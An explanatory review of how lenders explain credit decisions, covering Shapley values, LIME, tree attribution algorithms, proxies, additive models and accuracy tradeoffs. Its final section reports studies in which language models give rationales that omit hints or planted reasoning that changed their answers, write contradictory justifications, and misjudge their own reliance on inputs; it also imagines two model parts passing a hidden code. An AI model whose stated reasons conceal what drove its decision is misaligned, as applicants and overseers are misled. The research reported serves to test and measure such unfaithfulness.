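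LIME also fits a simple model, but it gives the most weight to cases that resemble the applicant. Its results describe how the credit model behaves near that applicant, so they may differ from the Shapley values no matter how many cases it samples. Suppose risk rises by 2 points as credit use goes from 10% to 60% and then stays flat. For an applicant at 90%, a Shapley value measured from 10% attributes all 2 points to credit use. If LIME uses only cases between 80% and 100%, it finds no effect and may leave credit use off the list. It would find some effect if the range extended below 60%.

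LIME users have to decide what counts as nearby, and FinRegLab warns that the explanations are relatively sensitive to this choice. Changing the number of samples can also change the results a lot. According to FinRegLab, use of LIME has declined, although some people still use it as a baseline for judging other tools.

An estimate can disagree with a stricter method and still be accurate. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, explained why a small model with three decision trees predicted that a person earned less than $50,000. Education and working hours together guaranteed the prediction, and so did education and marital status. LIME and SHAP both gave some credit to a separate input about family relationships, which the researchers proved irrelevant to the prediction. But such an input may change the model's score without being able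 to change the prediction, in which case a nonzero Shapley value would be correct.

### Two algorithms for decision trees

Many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort an applicant into a leaf, an endpoint that holds a number. Software can use this structure to compute attributions without trying every combination of inputs. The two common ways to do this handle an unknown input differently.

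The interventional algorithm fills in unknown inputs with values from people in a reference group, such as approved applicants, and averages the results to get the exact Shapley value for that group. The path-dependent algorithm needs no reference group. When it reaches a question about an unknown input, it follows both branches and averages them in proportion to how many training cases went each way, so its output depends on the order of the questions.

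Imagine that a lender trained a tree on 100 people. Forty had both late payments and high credit use, 40 had neither, ten had only late payments, and ten had only high credit use. The tree gives a risk score of 1 to anyone with both problems and 0 to everyone else. It can ask about either problem first without changing any score. For an applicant with both problems, the algorithms give these values:

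| Algorithm | Late payments | Credit use |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about late payments first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about credit use first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree, compared with all 100 people | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the tree splits on late payments first and the path-dependent algorithm is given only that the applicant has them, it follows that branch to the split on credit use. Of the 50 people with late payments, 40 also had high credit use, so it estimates a score of 0.8. If it is given only that the applicant has high credit use, it has to average over the first split, where half the people had late payments, and it estimates 0.5. The interventional algorithm estimates 0.5 in both cases. The path-dependent result therefore favours whichever feature the tree splits on first, even though the two trees give every applicant the same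 score.

In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues at the credit card company Discover constructed a similar pair of trees. The exact values were the same for both trees, but the path-dependent algorithm ranked different inputs first for a substantial share of the data. They also showed that more data doesn't fix the problem. Running the program for longer doesn't help either, because the algorithm doesn't use random sampling.

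The interventional algorithm takes longer because it processes every person in the reference group. Filom and colleagues give formulas for how the work grows for symmetric trees, which apply the same test at every node of a level. Ignoring constant factors, the path-dependent algorithm needs about 2,300 steps for a 64-leaf tree, while the interventional one needs about 64,000 with a reference group of 1,000 people. With 50 people, the interventional algorithm needs only 3,200, so a lender that compares each applicant with a small group would save little computation by choosing the path-dependent algorithm. A small group is a disadvantage only if it is meant to represent a larger population, because the average over 50 people can differ from the average over everyone.

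FinRegLab reports that practitioners often use the interventional algorithm for XGBoost, a popular type of tree model, because research suggests that it explains such models more accurately than the faster defaults. The extra computing seems well worth it for credit notices, because the main reason given to an applicant shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent questions happened to come first in a tree.

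### Proxy models

When lenders began using machine learning, some companies fitted a linear regression to the new model's outputs and explained the regression instead, which takes almost no computing. FinRegLab now concludes that proxy methods "should not be used for generating adverse action notices" because they can't accurately measure how important each input is in the original model.

A proxy can predict scores well and still give wrong reasons. Let *u* be 1 if an applicant has high credit use and *d* be 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment, with each 0 otherwise. Suppose the risk score is 2*u* + 3*ud*, so a missed payment raises the score only when credit use is high. If the four combinations of *u* and *d* are equally common, the best-fitting linear proxy is −0.75 + 3.5*u* + 1.5*d*.

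| High credit use | Missed payment | Model's score | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.75 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2.75 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 4.25 |

The proxy accounts for 87% of the variation in scores. But it adds 1.5 points for a missed payment even when the applicant uses little credit, a case where the real model adds nothing. If the lender refused such an applicant for some other reason, the notice could list a missed payment that had no effect on the decision. A more flexible proxy would do better here, but it would still misdescribe the real model wherever the two differed.

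A program can correct for that difference. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) score sampled mixtures for one case and fit a set of decision trees to the results. They compute the trees' Shapley values, estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors, and add the two. In the example, the proxy gives 1.5 to the missed payment and a complete correction subtracts 1.5, leaving the true value of zero. If the program scores every mixture, the corrected result is exact.

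Thies and colleagues tested their method on 54 datasets and found that it estimated interactions between inputs with lower error than the best earlier methods. The correction reliably improved attributions to single inputs. For interactions, it could add more error than it removed, especially with many inputs or when three or more interacted. As a rule of thumb, they recommend it for interactions mainly when a model has fewer than 30 inputs.

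FinRegLab's advice is sound for the proxies it describes, but it shouldn't rule out every method that uses a simpler model as an intermediate step. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a linear formula. A lender can reasonably use a proxy to speed up the calculation if the method also evaluates the original model and converges to that model's exact attributions.

### Amortised explainers

A lender using an amortised explainer does most of the computing before any applicant needs an explanation. FastSHAP, the explainer that Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same regression as KernelSHAP but fits it across many cases at once. It therefore doesn't need a training set of exact Shapley values, which would take a great deal of computing to produce.

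In a speed test, FastSHAP explained 1,000 small images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took about 454 minutes. But FastSHAP also took almost 694 minutes to train, so it would save time overall only after roughly 1,500 images. On a second image dataset, FastSHAP trained faster and KernelSHAP ran slower, so FastSHAP would save time overall after about 130 images.

A KernelSHAP estimate becomes more accurate with more computation, but an amortised explainer's accuracy is fixed once training ends. FastSHAP adjusts its output so that the contributions sum to the full gap in scores, and the researchers prove that this brings the values closer to the exact ones overall. But the adjustment adds the same amount to every input's contribution, so it doesn't change the ranking and can't correct a swap between, say, the fourth and fifth reasons.

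In 2024, Covert and colleagues found that rough estimates can be good enough to train an explainer. If KernelSHAP puts the contribution of credit use too high for one applicant and too low for a similar one, the explainer tends to learn a value in between. They trained a network on image attributions computed from only 512 KernelSHAP samples each. Its squared error matched that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples. The network also did better than KernelSHAP with the same total computing time, for training sets of 250 to 10,000 images.

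Training an explainer on rough estimates works only if the estimates have no consistent bias. Covert and colleagues confirmed that an explainer trained on a biased estimator did poorly. A lender that trained an explainer on path-dependent tree values would get a fast imitation of those values, including their bias toward whichever question came first. LIME was also harder to imitate, because the scale of its attributions varied from case to case.

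An amortised explainer's mistakes can be harder to notice than sampling errors. If a lender runs a sampling program twice and gets different reasons, it knows it needs more samples. The amortised explainer normally gives the same answer for the same applicant, even when it's wrong. It may also make the same mistake for a group of similar applicants, particularly if few people like them were in its training data. The main accuracy results for both methods measure distance from the exact values, so they don't show how often the top four inputs would match.

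FastSHAP's default settings cause a further problem for credit notices. By default, it estimates what the model would predict from only some of the inputs, filling in the rest with values that usually accompany them. Suppose a model uses only credit use, but people who use a lot of credit often miss payments. Learning that someone missed a payment would raise the expected score, so FastSHAP could attribute part of the score to missed payments even though the model ignores them. For a notice, a lender should use a version that compares the applicant with fixed reference values. Jethani and colleagues tested that version on marketing data and found a similar speed advantage.

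Several newer methods aim to compute this default type of attribution more accurately or quickly. In *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) train a network to learn which input values occur together, and warn that some earlier networks of this kind added their own error. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a model pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, which makes the necessary predictions without further training. Such attributions may be useful for studying the data, but greater accuracy wouldn't make them safe for a credit notice. Other researchers have extended amortised explainers to new types of model, such as neural operators in *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which take a whole function as input, such as temperatures across a region.

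### Reusing a stored attribution

Storing an attribution takes even less computing than predicting one, and a stored attribution is better than a new one for explaining a past decision. If an applicant asks for the reasons a month after a refusal, the lender has to explain the decision it made at the time. Running the current model on the applicant's current data could give reasons that played no part in that decision. The lender should therefore keep the original attribution, or everything needed to reproduce it.

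A stored attribution may be wrong when the same person applies again. Suppose the earlier score, 2*u* + 3*ud*, is compared with a reference profile that has neither high credit use (*u*) nor missed payments (*d*). In January, an applicant has high credit use but no missed payments (*u* = 1, *d* = 0), so the score is 2, all of it due to credit use. By March, the applicant has missed a payment (*u* = 1, *d* = 1), and the score has risen to 5.

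| | Credit use | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in January | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Exact values in March | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

A March notice based on the stored values would omit the missed payment, even though the score would have been 3 points lower without it. The stored value for credit use is also outdated, because credit use now adds to the risk in combination with the missed payment. The lender therefore can't correct the stored attribution just by adding a value for the missed payment.

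The lender can check the stored values by comparing totals. They sum to 2, but the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score is now 5. The lender has to compute the new score anyway, so the check takes almost no extra computation. But a matching total doesn't prove that the reasons are right. If a short credit history also added 2 points, an applicant with only that problem would have the same total as one with only high credit use.

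The same danger arises when a lender reuses an attribution from a similar applicant. Two people can match on every input except one missed payment, which may be the reason the notice should give. With decision trees, the lender can identify cases where reuse is safe. If two applicants fall on the same side of every threshold the model uses, the model gives them the same score. Their scores also stay equal when the same inputs are replaced with the reference profile's values, so their exact attributions are identical.

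For symmetric trees, Filom and colleagues use this fact to calculate the contributions at every leaf in advance and store them in tables, instead of storing attributions for each person. To explain a new applicant's score, a program finds the applicant's leaf in each tree and adds up the stored contributions. In the 64-leaf example, that takes about six steps per tree, compared with thousands for the other algorithms. The stored values don't become outdated when an applicant's circumstances change, because the program looks up a new leaf. They remain valid as long as the lender uses the same model and reference population.

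For other kinds of model, a program can start from an old explanation and test it on the new case. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) did this in *MAnchors* for explanations that consist of a rule, meaning a few facts that are usually enough to produce the model's answer. They point out that simple storage works badly for text and images because exact matches are rare. Even a close match may not fit. For example, the word "best" may explain one positive film review, but it can't explain a positive sentence that contains "nice" instead.

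The program stores a loose version of each rule. When a similar case arrives, it replaces the old facts with their nearest equivalents in the new case, then adds further facts until the rule is reliable enough in tests on the model. When explaining Llama 3 8B, a language model, this was 8.74 times as fast as starting from scratch and needed 87% fewer samples. The final rules were about as faithful as those from the original method. This is good evidence for using stored rules as a starting point, but not for reusing an old explanation unchanged, since the program tested every rule on the new case.

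### When the model or the reference group changes

An attribution can become outdated even if the applicant stays the same, because it also depends on the reference profile. If the lender switched to a reference profile with high credit use and no missed payments, the March value for credit use would fall from 3.5 to 0, and the value for the missed payment would rise from 1.5 to 3.

This can happen gradually if a lender defines its reference group as recently approved applicants. Their finances may change during a recession, or the lender may start advertising to different people. If the lender keeps the model and the reference group fixed, a change in who applies doesn't alter the correct attribution for any given application. But an amortised explainer can still become less accurate if the new applicants differ from those in its training data.

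After a model update, any stored attribution may be wrong, including the tables for tree models and anything an amortised explainer has learned. FinRegLab notes that models trained on different data samples or with different settings will produce somewhat different results. Some tree software also considers only a random selection of inputs at certain steps. The new model may rely on a different one of several overlapping inputs, such as average card balance instead of current card balance. Grouping these inputs under one reason would hide that switch, but it wouldn't help if the new model gave card balances as a whole much less weight.

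In the simulated credit data from the study of comparison groups, replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for 6.8% of refused applicants, and changing the comparison group changed it for 32%. A lender that made either change but kept its stored attributions would give those applicants an outdated leading reason. These rough figures suggest that keeping stored attributions could be a bigger problem after updating the comparison group than after updating the model. But the two comparison groups differed by design, and a routine update would probably change far fewer leading reasons.

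Few studies seem to measure directly how often stored attributions give the wrong reasons. *MAnchors* tests rules that its program has adapted to each new case. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) finds that stored records preserve useful attributions more efficiently in a small language model. However, those attributions trace an output to training examples, not its inputs. Neither result shows how many credit notices would change.

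A lender could measure this itself by recalculating a random sample of stored attributions and counting how many notices would list different reasons. FinRegLab says some institutions already monitor whether similar applicants receive similar reasons, and whether the mix of reasons shifts over time. This monitoring could reveal a sudden change after a model update, but it would be less likely to catch stored attributions that no longer match the model, because reusing old attributions keeps the mix of reasons stable.

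## Can a model be built so that its cheap explanation is exact?

Sampling, proxies and stored attributions explain an existing model. A lender can also choose the model with the explanation in mind. If the score is a sum of terms that each depend on only one input, a program can find an input's contribution by looking up its term's value for the applicant and subtracting the value for a reference profile. The result is the exact Shapley value for whatever reference profile the lender has chosen.

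Points scorecards and logistic regression, the standard statistical model in lending, both work this way. In logistic regression, the weighted sum gives the log-odds of default. But one weight per input is restrictive, because going from using 10% of available credit to using 20% has to add as much risk as going from 80% to 90%.

### Curves instead of weights

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

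$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

Here *p* is the probability of default, β₀ is a constant, and *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the amount that input *j* adds when its value is *x*ⱼ. If the reference profile has the value *r*ⱼ, input *j* contributes *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ).

Microsoft Research developed a widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its explanations of single predictions as exact. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) explains how an EBM learns the curves. The training program fits a small decision tree to one input, which slightly reduces the model's remaining errors, and then moves on to the next input. Training may take as many as ten thousand iterations. Because each tree uses only one input, the program can merge all of an input's trees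 into a single curve.

The curve is really a table, since an EBM assigns a constant contribution to each range of values, as *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) notes. An invented table for credit use might look like this:

| Share of credit in use | Added to log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| 0–9% | 0.3 |
| 10–29% | 0 |
| 30–59% | 0.4 |
| 60–89% | 0.9 |
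| 90% or more | 1.4 |

Compared with a reference of 20% credit usage, an applicant at 95% has a contribution of 1.4 and an applicant at 5% has a contribution of 0.3. The table shows that using more credit would lower the risk of the applicant at 5%, so a program can avoid the phrase "credit usage too high" for that applicant.

Without interactions, several of the conflicts from earlier sections disappear. The Shapley value of a factor equals the effect of correcting that factor alone, and the contributions under one reason add up to exactly the group's own value. But the lender still has to choose a reference profile, and a different one can change the order of the reasons. Overlapping inputs can also still swap importance when the lender retrains the model.

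The contributions are exact in log-odds, which few applicants would understand. Suppose an applicant's log-odds of default would be −3, but two problems each add 1. The probability of default is 5% with neither problem, 12% with one and 27% with both, so whichever problem the program adds second seems to matter twice as much. Converting to probability doesn't affect the ranking, because a factor that adds more log-odds also adds more probability to any given combination of other factors. But a notice shouldn't say "your credit use added 15 percentage points" without specifying the comparison.

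EBMs can also include terms for pairs of inputs. The lender then has to report each pair as one reason or divide its effect between the two inputs, which can still be done quickly and exactly. But pairs can be hard to explain. In a model that Schwartz and colleagues trained on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, the term for income and loan amount assigned more risk to high earners with small loans than to low earners with large ones. The separate curves for income and loan amount both made sense. Since the pair term only corrects those two curves, the total may have been reasonable too, but a notice that reported the pair by itself would confuse an applicant. Including nine pairs improved the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies defaults, by at most 0.4%, so a lender could have left them out with little effect on performance.

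### Scores that move in only one direction

A monotonic constraint, like the one Nair and colleagues recommend for overdue accounts, allows inputs to interact but fixes the direction of an input's effect when the other inputs stay the same. In a model made of decision trees, the training program rejects splits that would break the constraint and limits the values it assigns further down the tree.

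The constraint guarantees the sign of an attribution. If an applicant has more late payments than the reference profile, switching late payments to the applicant's value can't lower the score, whichever other features have already been switched. The baseline Shapley value for late payments therefore can't be negative, and the lender knows this without calculating the value.

The constraint does not determine the size of a factor's contribution. The score 2*u* + 3*ud* from the last section satisfies the constraint for both high credit use (*u*) and a missed payment (*d*), yet the missed payment adds 3 points when credit use is high and nothing otherwise. A lender with a constrained model still needs an attribution method, and still has to choose how to handle interactions and which reference profiles to use.

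The guarantee also applies only when the other inputs stay fixed. An applicant who closes a credit card to reduce the number of open accounts may then use a larger share of the remaining credit, and the total score could rise.

A constraint also doesn't ensure that the direction it imposes is sensible. One company in the Stanford and FinRegLab experiment supplied a tree model with constraints on 187 inputs. According to Blattner and colleagues, the company set them automatically from an analysis of SHAP values. The data provider had hidden the names of some inputs, which made it harder to set the constraints from knowledge of lending. If a chance pattern in the data makes a harmless input look risky, this procedure can force the model to treat that input as risky.

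### Text models that select a passage first

Some text models have two parts, a selector that picks out a passage and a predictor that receives only that passage. Suppose a loan officer writes, "Repaid two earlier loans on time but lost her job in May." The selector picks "lost her job in May", and the predictor estimates a high risk. The lender can show the passage as an explanation with no further computation, because the model has already selected it.

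This design guarantees that the predictor didn't read the words about the earlier loans, but it doesn't show how the predictor used the words it received. The estimate may have depended on the lost job or on the word "her". If the lender refused the loan because the applicant was a woman, that would be illegal discrimination. To find out, the lender would have to change individual words and run the predictor again.

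Rudin (2018) makes a similar point about images in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her heat maps show which areas of a dog photo mattered for each of two labels a classifier could give it. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so knowing which areas mattered explains very little about why the classifier gave the photo one label rather than the other.

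The selector is a further problem because it reads the whole text, so its choice of passage can carry information. In an extreme case, a selector and predictor trained together could develop a code in which the selector picks a comma from every favourable note and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The predictor would then be accurate even though the selected text meant nothing to a reader. Requiring whole sentences, or training the two parts separately, makes such a code less likely. But the selector may still choose a sensible-looking passage because of something elsewhere in the note, so a full explanation would have to cover the selector too.

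Rudin describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photo with parts of training photos, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adding up the weighted similarities. The explanation shows the similarities that determine the answer. However, a neural network calculates them, so the explanation doesn't fully show why two heads count as similar.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

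Rudin argues that people shouldn't use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when they could use interpretable models. Her first premise is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, a lender could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

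That reasoning fits proxy models better than Shapley values, which don't try to reproduce the model, although applicants can still mistake them for advice.

The second premise is that a black box is often unnecessary. A lender has a limited number of past loans, and many models may predict them almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that a large and varied set probably includes at least one interpretable model. Her argument is a reason to look for such a model, though it can't prove that one exists for a particular dataset.

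Rudin also offers evidence from a 2018 contest held by the credit scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan default and then explain it. She reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and that an additive model won one of the prizes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remainder could still be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

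Simple models can also prevent mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 factors. Rudin says it is about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and past offences. If staff entered 1% of the factors incorrectly, about 73% of people would have at least one error among 130 entries. Three facts are much easier to check. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the researchers find and correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

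Rudin mainly argues that when a mistake could deny someone a loan or their freedom, an organisation should have to show that a black box is more accurate before it accepts the risk of misleading explanations. This argument doesn't require her to prove that an interpretable model always exists. She concedes that building one can take more computing time and expertise, and that some applications might require a black box, although she hadn't encountered any. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, less strictly, requiring organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

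### How much accuracy does a lender give up?

Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) argues that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". A less accurate model either approves more people who can't repay or refuses more who can. The company says its own models have in many cases raised approval rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing defaults. Zest AI sells these models, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the harm it describes is real, and an exact explanation does little for someone a more accurate model would have approved.

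Researchers often measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the Stanford and FinRegLab experiment, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and XGBoost had 0.871, so XGBoost ranked about five more of every 100 such pairs correctly.

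The logistic regression used 44 inputs and XGBoost used 652, so the difference between their scores combines the effect of a more flexible model with the effect of more information. People often cite figures like these as the performance lost to interpretability, but the researchers would have had to run both models on the same inputs to separate the two effects. They did train a small neural network on the 44 inputs, and it scored only 0.802, so flexibility alone didn't guarantee an improvement. But they tuned the two small models by hand and the large ones with an automated search. They had also chosen the 44 inputs with a linear method, which could miss inputs that matter only in combination.

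The companies' own models scored between 0.844 and 0.871. One of them used just 20 inputs and a proprietary method designed for transparency. Blattner and colleagues don't reveal which score belongs to which model, but even the lowest is well above the logistic regression's 0.820, so part of the improvement didn't require hundreds of inputs. Because the method is secret, we can't tell whether its explanations were exact.

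Schwartz and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving three models the same 87 inputs about Lending Club loans. They trained the models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for the EBM. They didn't tune the models extensively, so the EBM's small lead may not mean much, but there was no sign that its exact explanations reduced its accuracy. Using more than ten inputs didn't substantially improve the results.

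Logistic regression can do much worse than XGBoost. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports AUCs for predicting card defaults in Taiwan that work out at about 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for XGBoost. That is a good reason to doubt a model that fits only straight lines, but it doesn't show whether an additive model with curves would have closed the gap.

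*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that researchers keep updating with new methods, provides a broader comparison. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives its results for 99 methods on 51 datasets from many fields. The Elo rating reflects how often a method beats the others. The last column is the average percentage by which switching to the best method for each dataset would reduce the error.

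| Method | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| Kumo-Tabular, the top method | 1,957 | 4% |

The ratings imply that XGBoost would beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, although the gap in error is small. Both are far behind Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model. Such models learn from a huge collection of tables, often artificial ones. To make a prediction, they take in a lender's past cases along with the new one, usually without further training. They have no fixed curve for each input that a program could look up.

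These models also do well in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and the newest foundation models had the best average results. Their advantage was largest when the data contained few cases or few defaults. Rudin's claim that algorithms perform about equally well on structured data is therefore harder to defend now than it was in 2018, particularly for a small lender or a new type of loan. But the results support her demand for a comparison, because the accuracy lost by requiring an exact explanation clearly varies from one dataset to another.

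Interpretable models also differ in accuracy and training time. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as default, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for especially simple models also took much longer to train, so this one-time training may use up some of the computation saved on each explanation.

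### Complicated inputs in a simple sum

Zest AI also argues that interpretable models aren't as simple as they look. It says they may have dozens of inputs, many of them ratios or combinations of several facts, and that lenders use computers to produce the reasons anyway. The last point is weak, since a computer can subtract two numbers exactly. The point about inputs is stronger. In an extreme case, an input could be an internal rating, like the loan grade in Pratama and Tseng's model, that was produced by a black box. Knowing the rating's exact contribution would then tell an applicant almost nothing.

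Combining a few facts into one input can be useful. If missed payments matter only when credit use is high, a lender can create an input called "missed a payment while using over 80% of available credit". The additive model then captures the interaction, and the input's reported contribution is still exact. An applicant can understand and check this input, but probably not one that combines ten facts. Rudin's claim about accuracy covers only data with meaningful inputs, so a lender can't use it to defend a model that needs obscure ones.

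Kanziga and colleagues add a separate, visible XGBoost correction to a logistic regression. For each person, they calculate how much of the two parts combined comes from the logistic regression, and they treat a case as fully interpretable if that share is at least 90%. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese test cases met that standard. A lender that explained every decision from the logistic regression alone would have exact figures for that part of the score but none for the XGBoost correction.

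They also tested the method on survey data from four East African countries, where the model predicted who had a bank account. The correction exceeded 30% of the total more often for rural people than for urban people (by 18 percentage points) and more often for people with little schooling (by 32 points). This suggests that disadvantaged applicants might get worse explanations, but some of the gap may come from the measure itself. The logistic regression's share is calculated from the probability it predicts, so a correction of the same size is a larger share for people with a low predicted chance of having an account.

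## Does a language model's short rationale report how it decided?

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can easily get a reason for each decision by asking the model to add a sentence to its answer. Suppose a bank's prompt contains an application and a loan officer's note suggesting that the bank decline it. The model declines the application and gives the applicant's low income relative to the size of the loan as the reason. The income may be low, but if the model would have approved the same application without the note, its rationale omits the note that decided the outcome.

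### Before or after the answer

A rationale written after the answer can't have affected it, because each piece of text a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. The rationale may still be accurate, since the model can use the loan application again when it explains the answer. But the model might mention low income just because people often give it as a reason for refusing a loan.

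A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but the officer's note can still affect the decision directly, even if the reasoning discusses only income. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a typical case in which a misleading hint changes the answer but barely changes the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues showing that models can also keep reasoning long after they have committed to an answer.

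The note could also affect the decision by changing the reasoning. It might lead the model to write mostly about the application's weaknesses, and that text might then lead the model to decline. The reasoning would then have contributed to the decision, but a reader couldn't tell that the note had shaped the reasoning.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the tests cut short the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it or reworded it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still answer correctly after such changes, so those answers can't have depended entirely on the text. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, later studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model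 needs it to do the task well. A model probably needs written steps for a long calculation, but it may not need them to approve or decline a short application.

Even when a model's reasoning affects its answer, a later explanation may not mention that reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted sentences in models' reasoning that told them to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein. Some of the planted text included a mild justification, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and some included a declaration of hatred for humans. The planted text changed what the models wrote, but their explanations generally didn't disclose it.

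### Planting a hint

Researchers can't see everything that influenced a model's answer, so they test its explanation by adding a known influence. In a hint test, they ask the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the explanation mentions it. The bank could do this by rerunning the model without the officer's note.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) popularised such tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, one version reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the ordering.

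*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports hint tests on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models often mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, though reasoning models are still more faithful than models that don't reason at length.

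The result also depends on which text the researchers read. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their answer text. A company that showed customers only the answer and its rationale would leave out most of the acknowledgements. These percentages probably overstate how often the models admitted relying on a hint, because a model can mention a hint without saying it made a difference.

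*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites a study by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) that found unfaithful reasoning even on realistic prompts with no planted hints or other added bias. Some models leaned towards yes or no on certain questions and wrote contradictory justifications to match. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one applicant earns more than another, and yes again when asked the reverse.

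More recent models also describe themselves inaccurately. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that process both text and images how much their answers would change if one type of input were missing, then removed that input and measured the change. Two Gemma 4 models underestimated the change in all 16 comparisons without a chain of thought and in all 16 with one. The chain of thought hardly reduced the median gap, which was 42.1% without it and 40.9% with it.

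*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) reports that no leading AI developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness results. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but they use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't cover it systematically in its safety reports.

### Can an explanation be faithful without mentioning the hint?

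In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava ran several experiments to support their view that hint tests can label explanations unfaithful when they are only incomplete. They first reproduced the usual result by giving three small models hints in the form of a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it.

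They then ran other tests on the same chains of thought. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. They also trained a model to forget individual reasoning steps. For one of the Llama models, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. The reasoning had therefore affected some answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

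They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. This involves mixing prompts and reasoning from different runs, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 40% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 35% |

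Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning raises the probability by 30 points, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original prompt but swapping in the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it by 25 points, which is the indirect effect. The professor's opinion had an indirect effect for every small model and dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. With the metadata tag, which revealed an answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

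Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. They infer that many omissions reflect a lack of space. But 16 independent attempts would also reach about 89% if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor. A customer normally sees a single rationale, which would then probably omit the professor. Extra attempts barely increased these small models' mentions of the metadata tag or the black squares, so by the researchers' own reasoning, lack of space doesn't explain those omissions.

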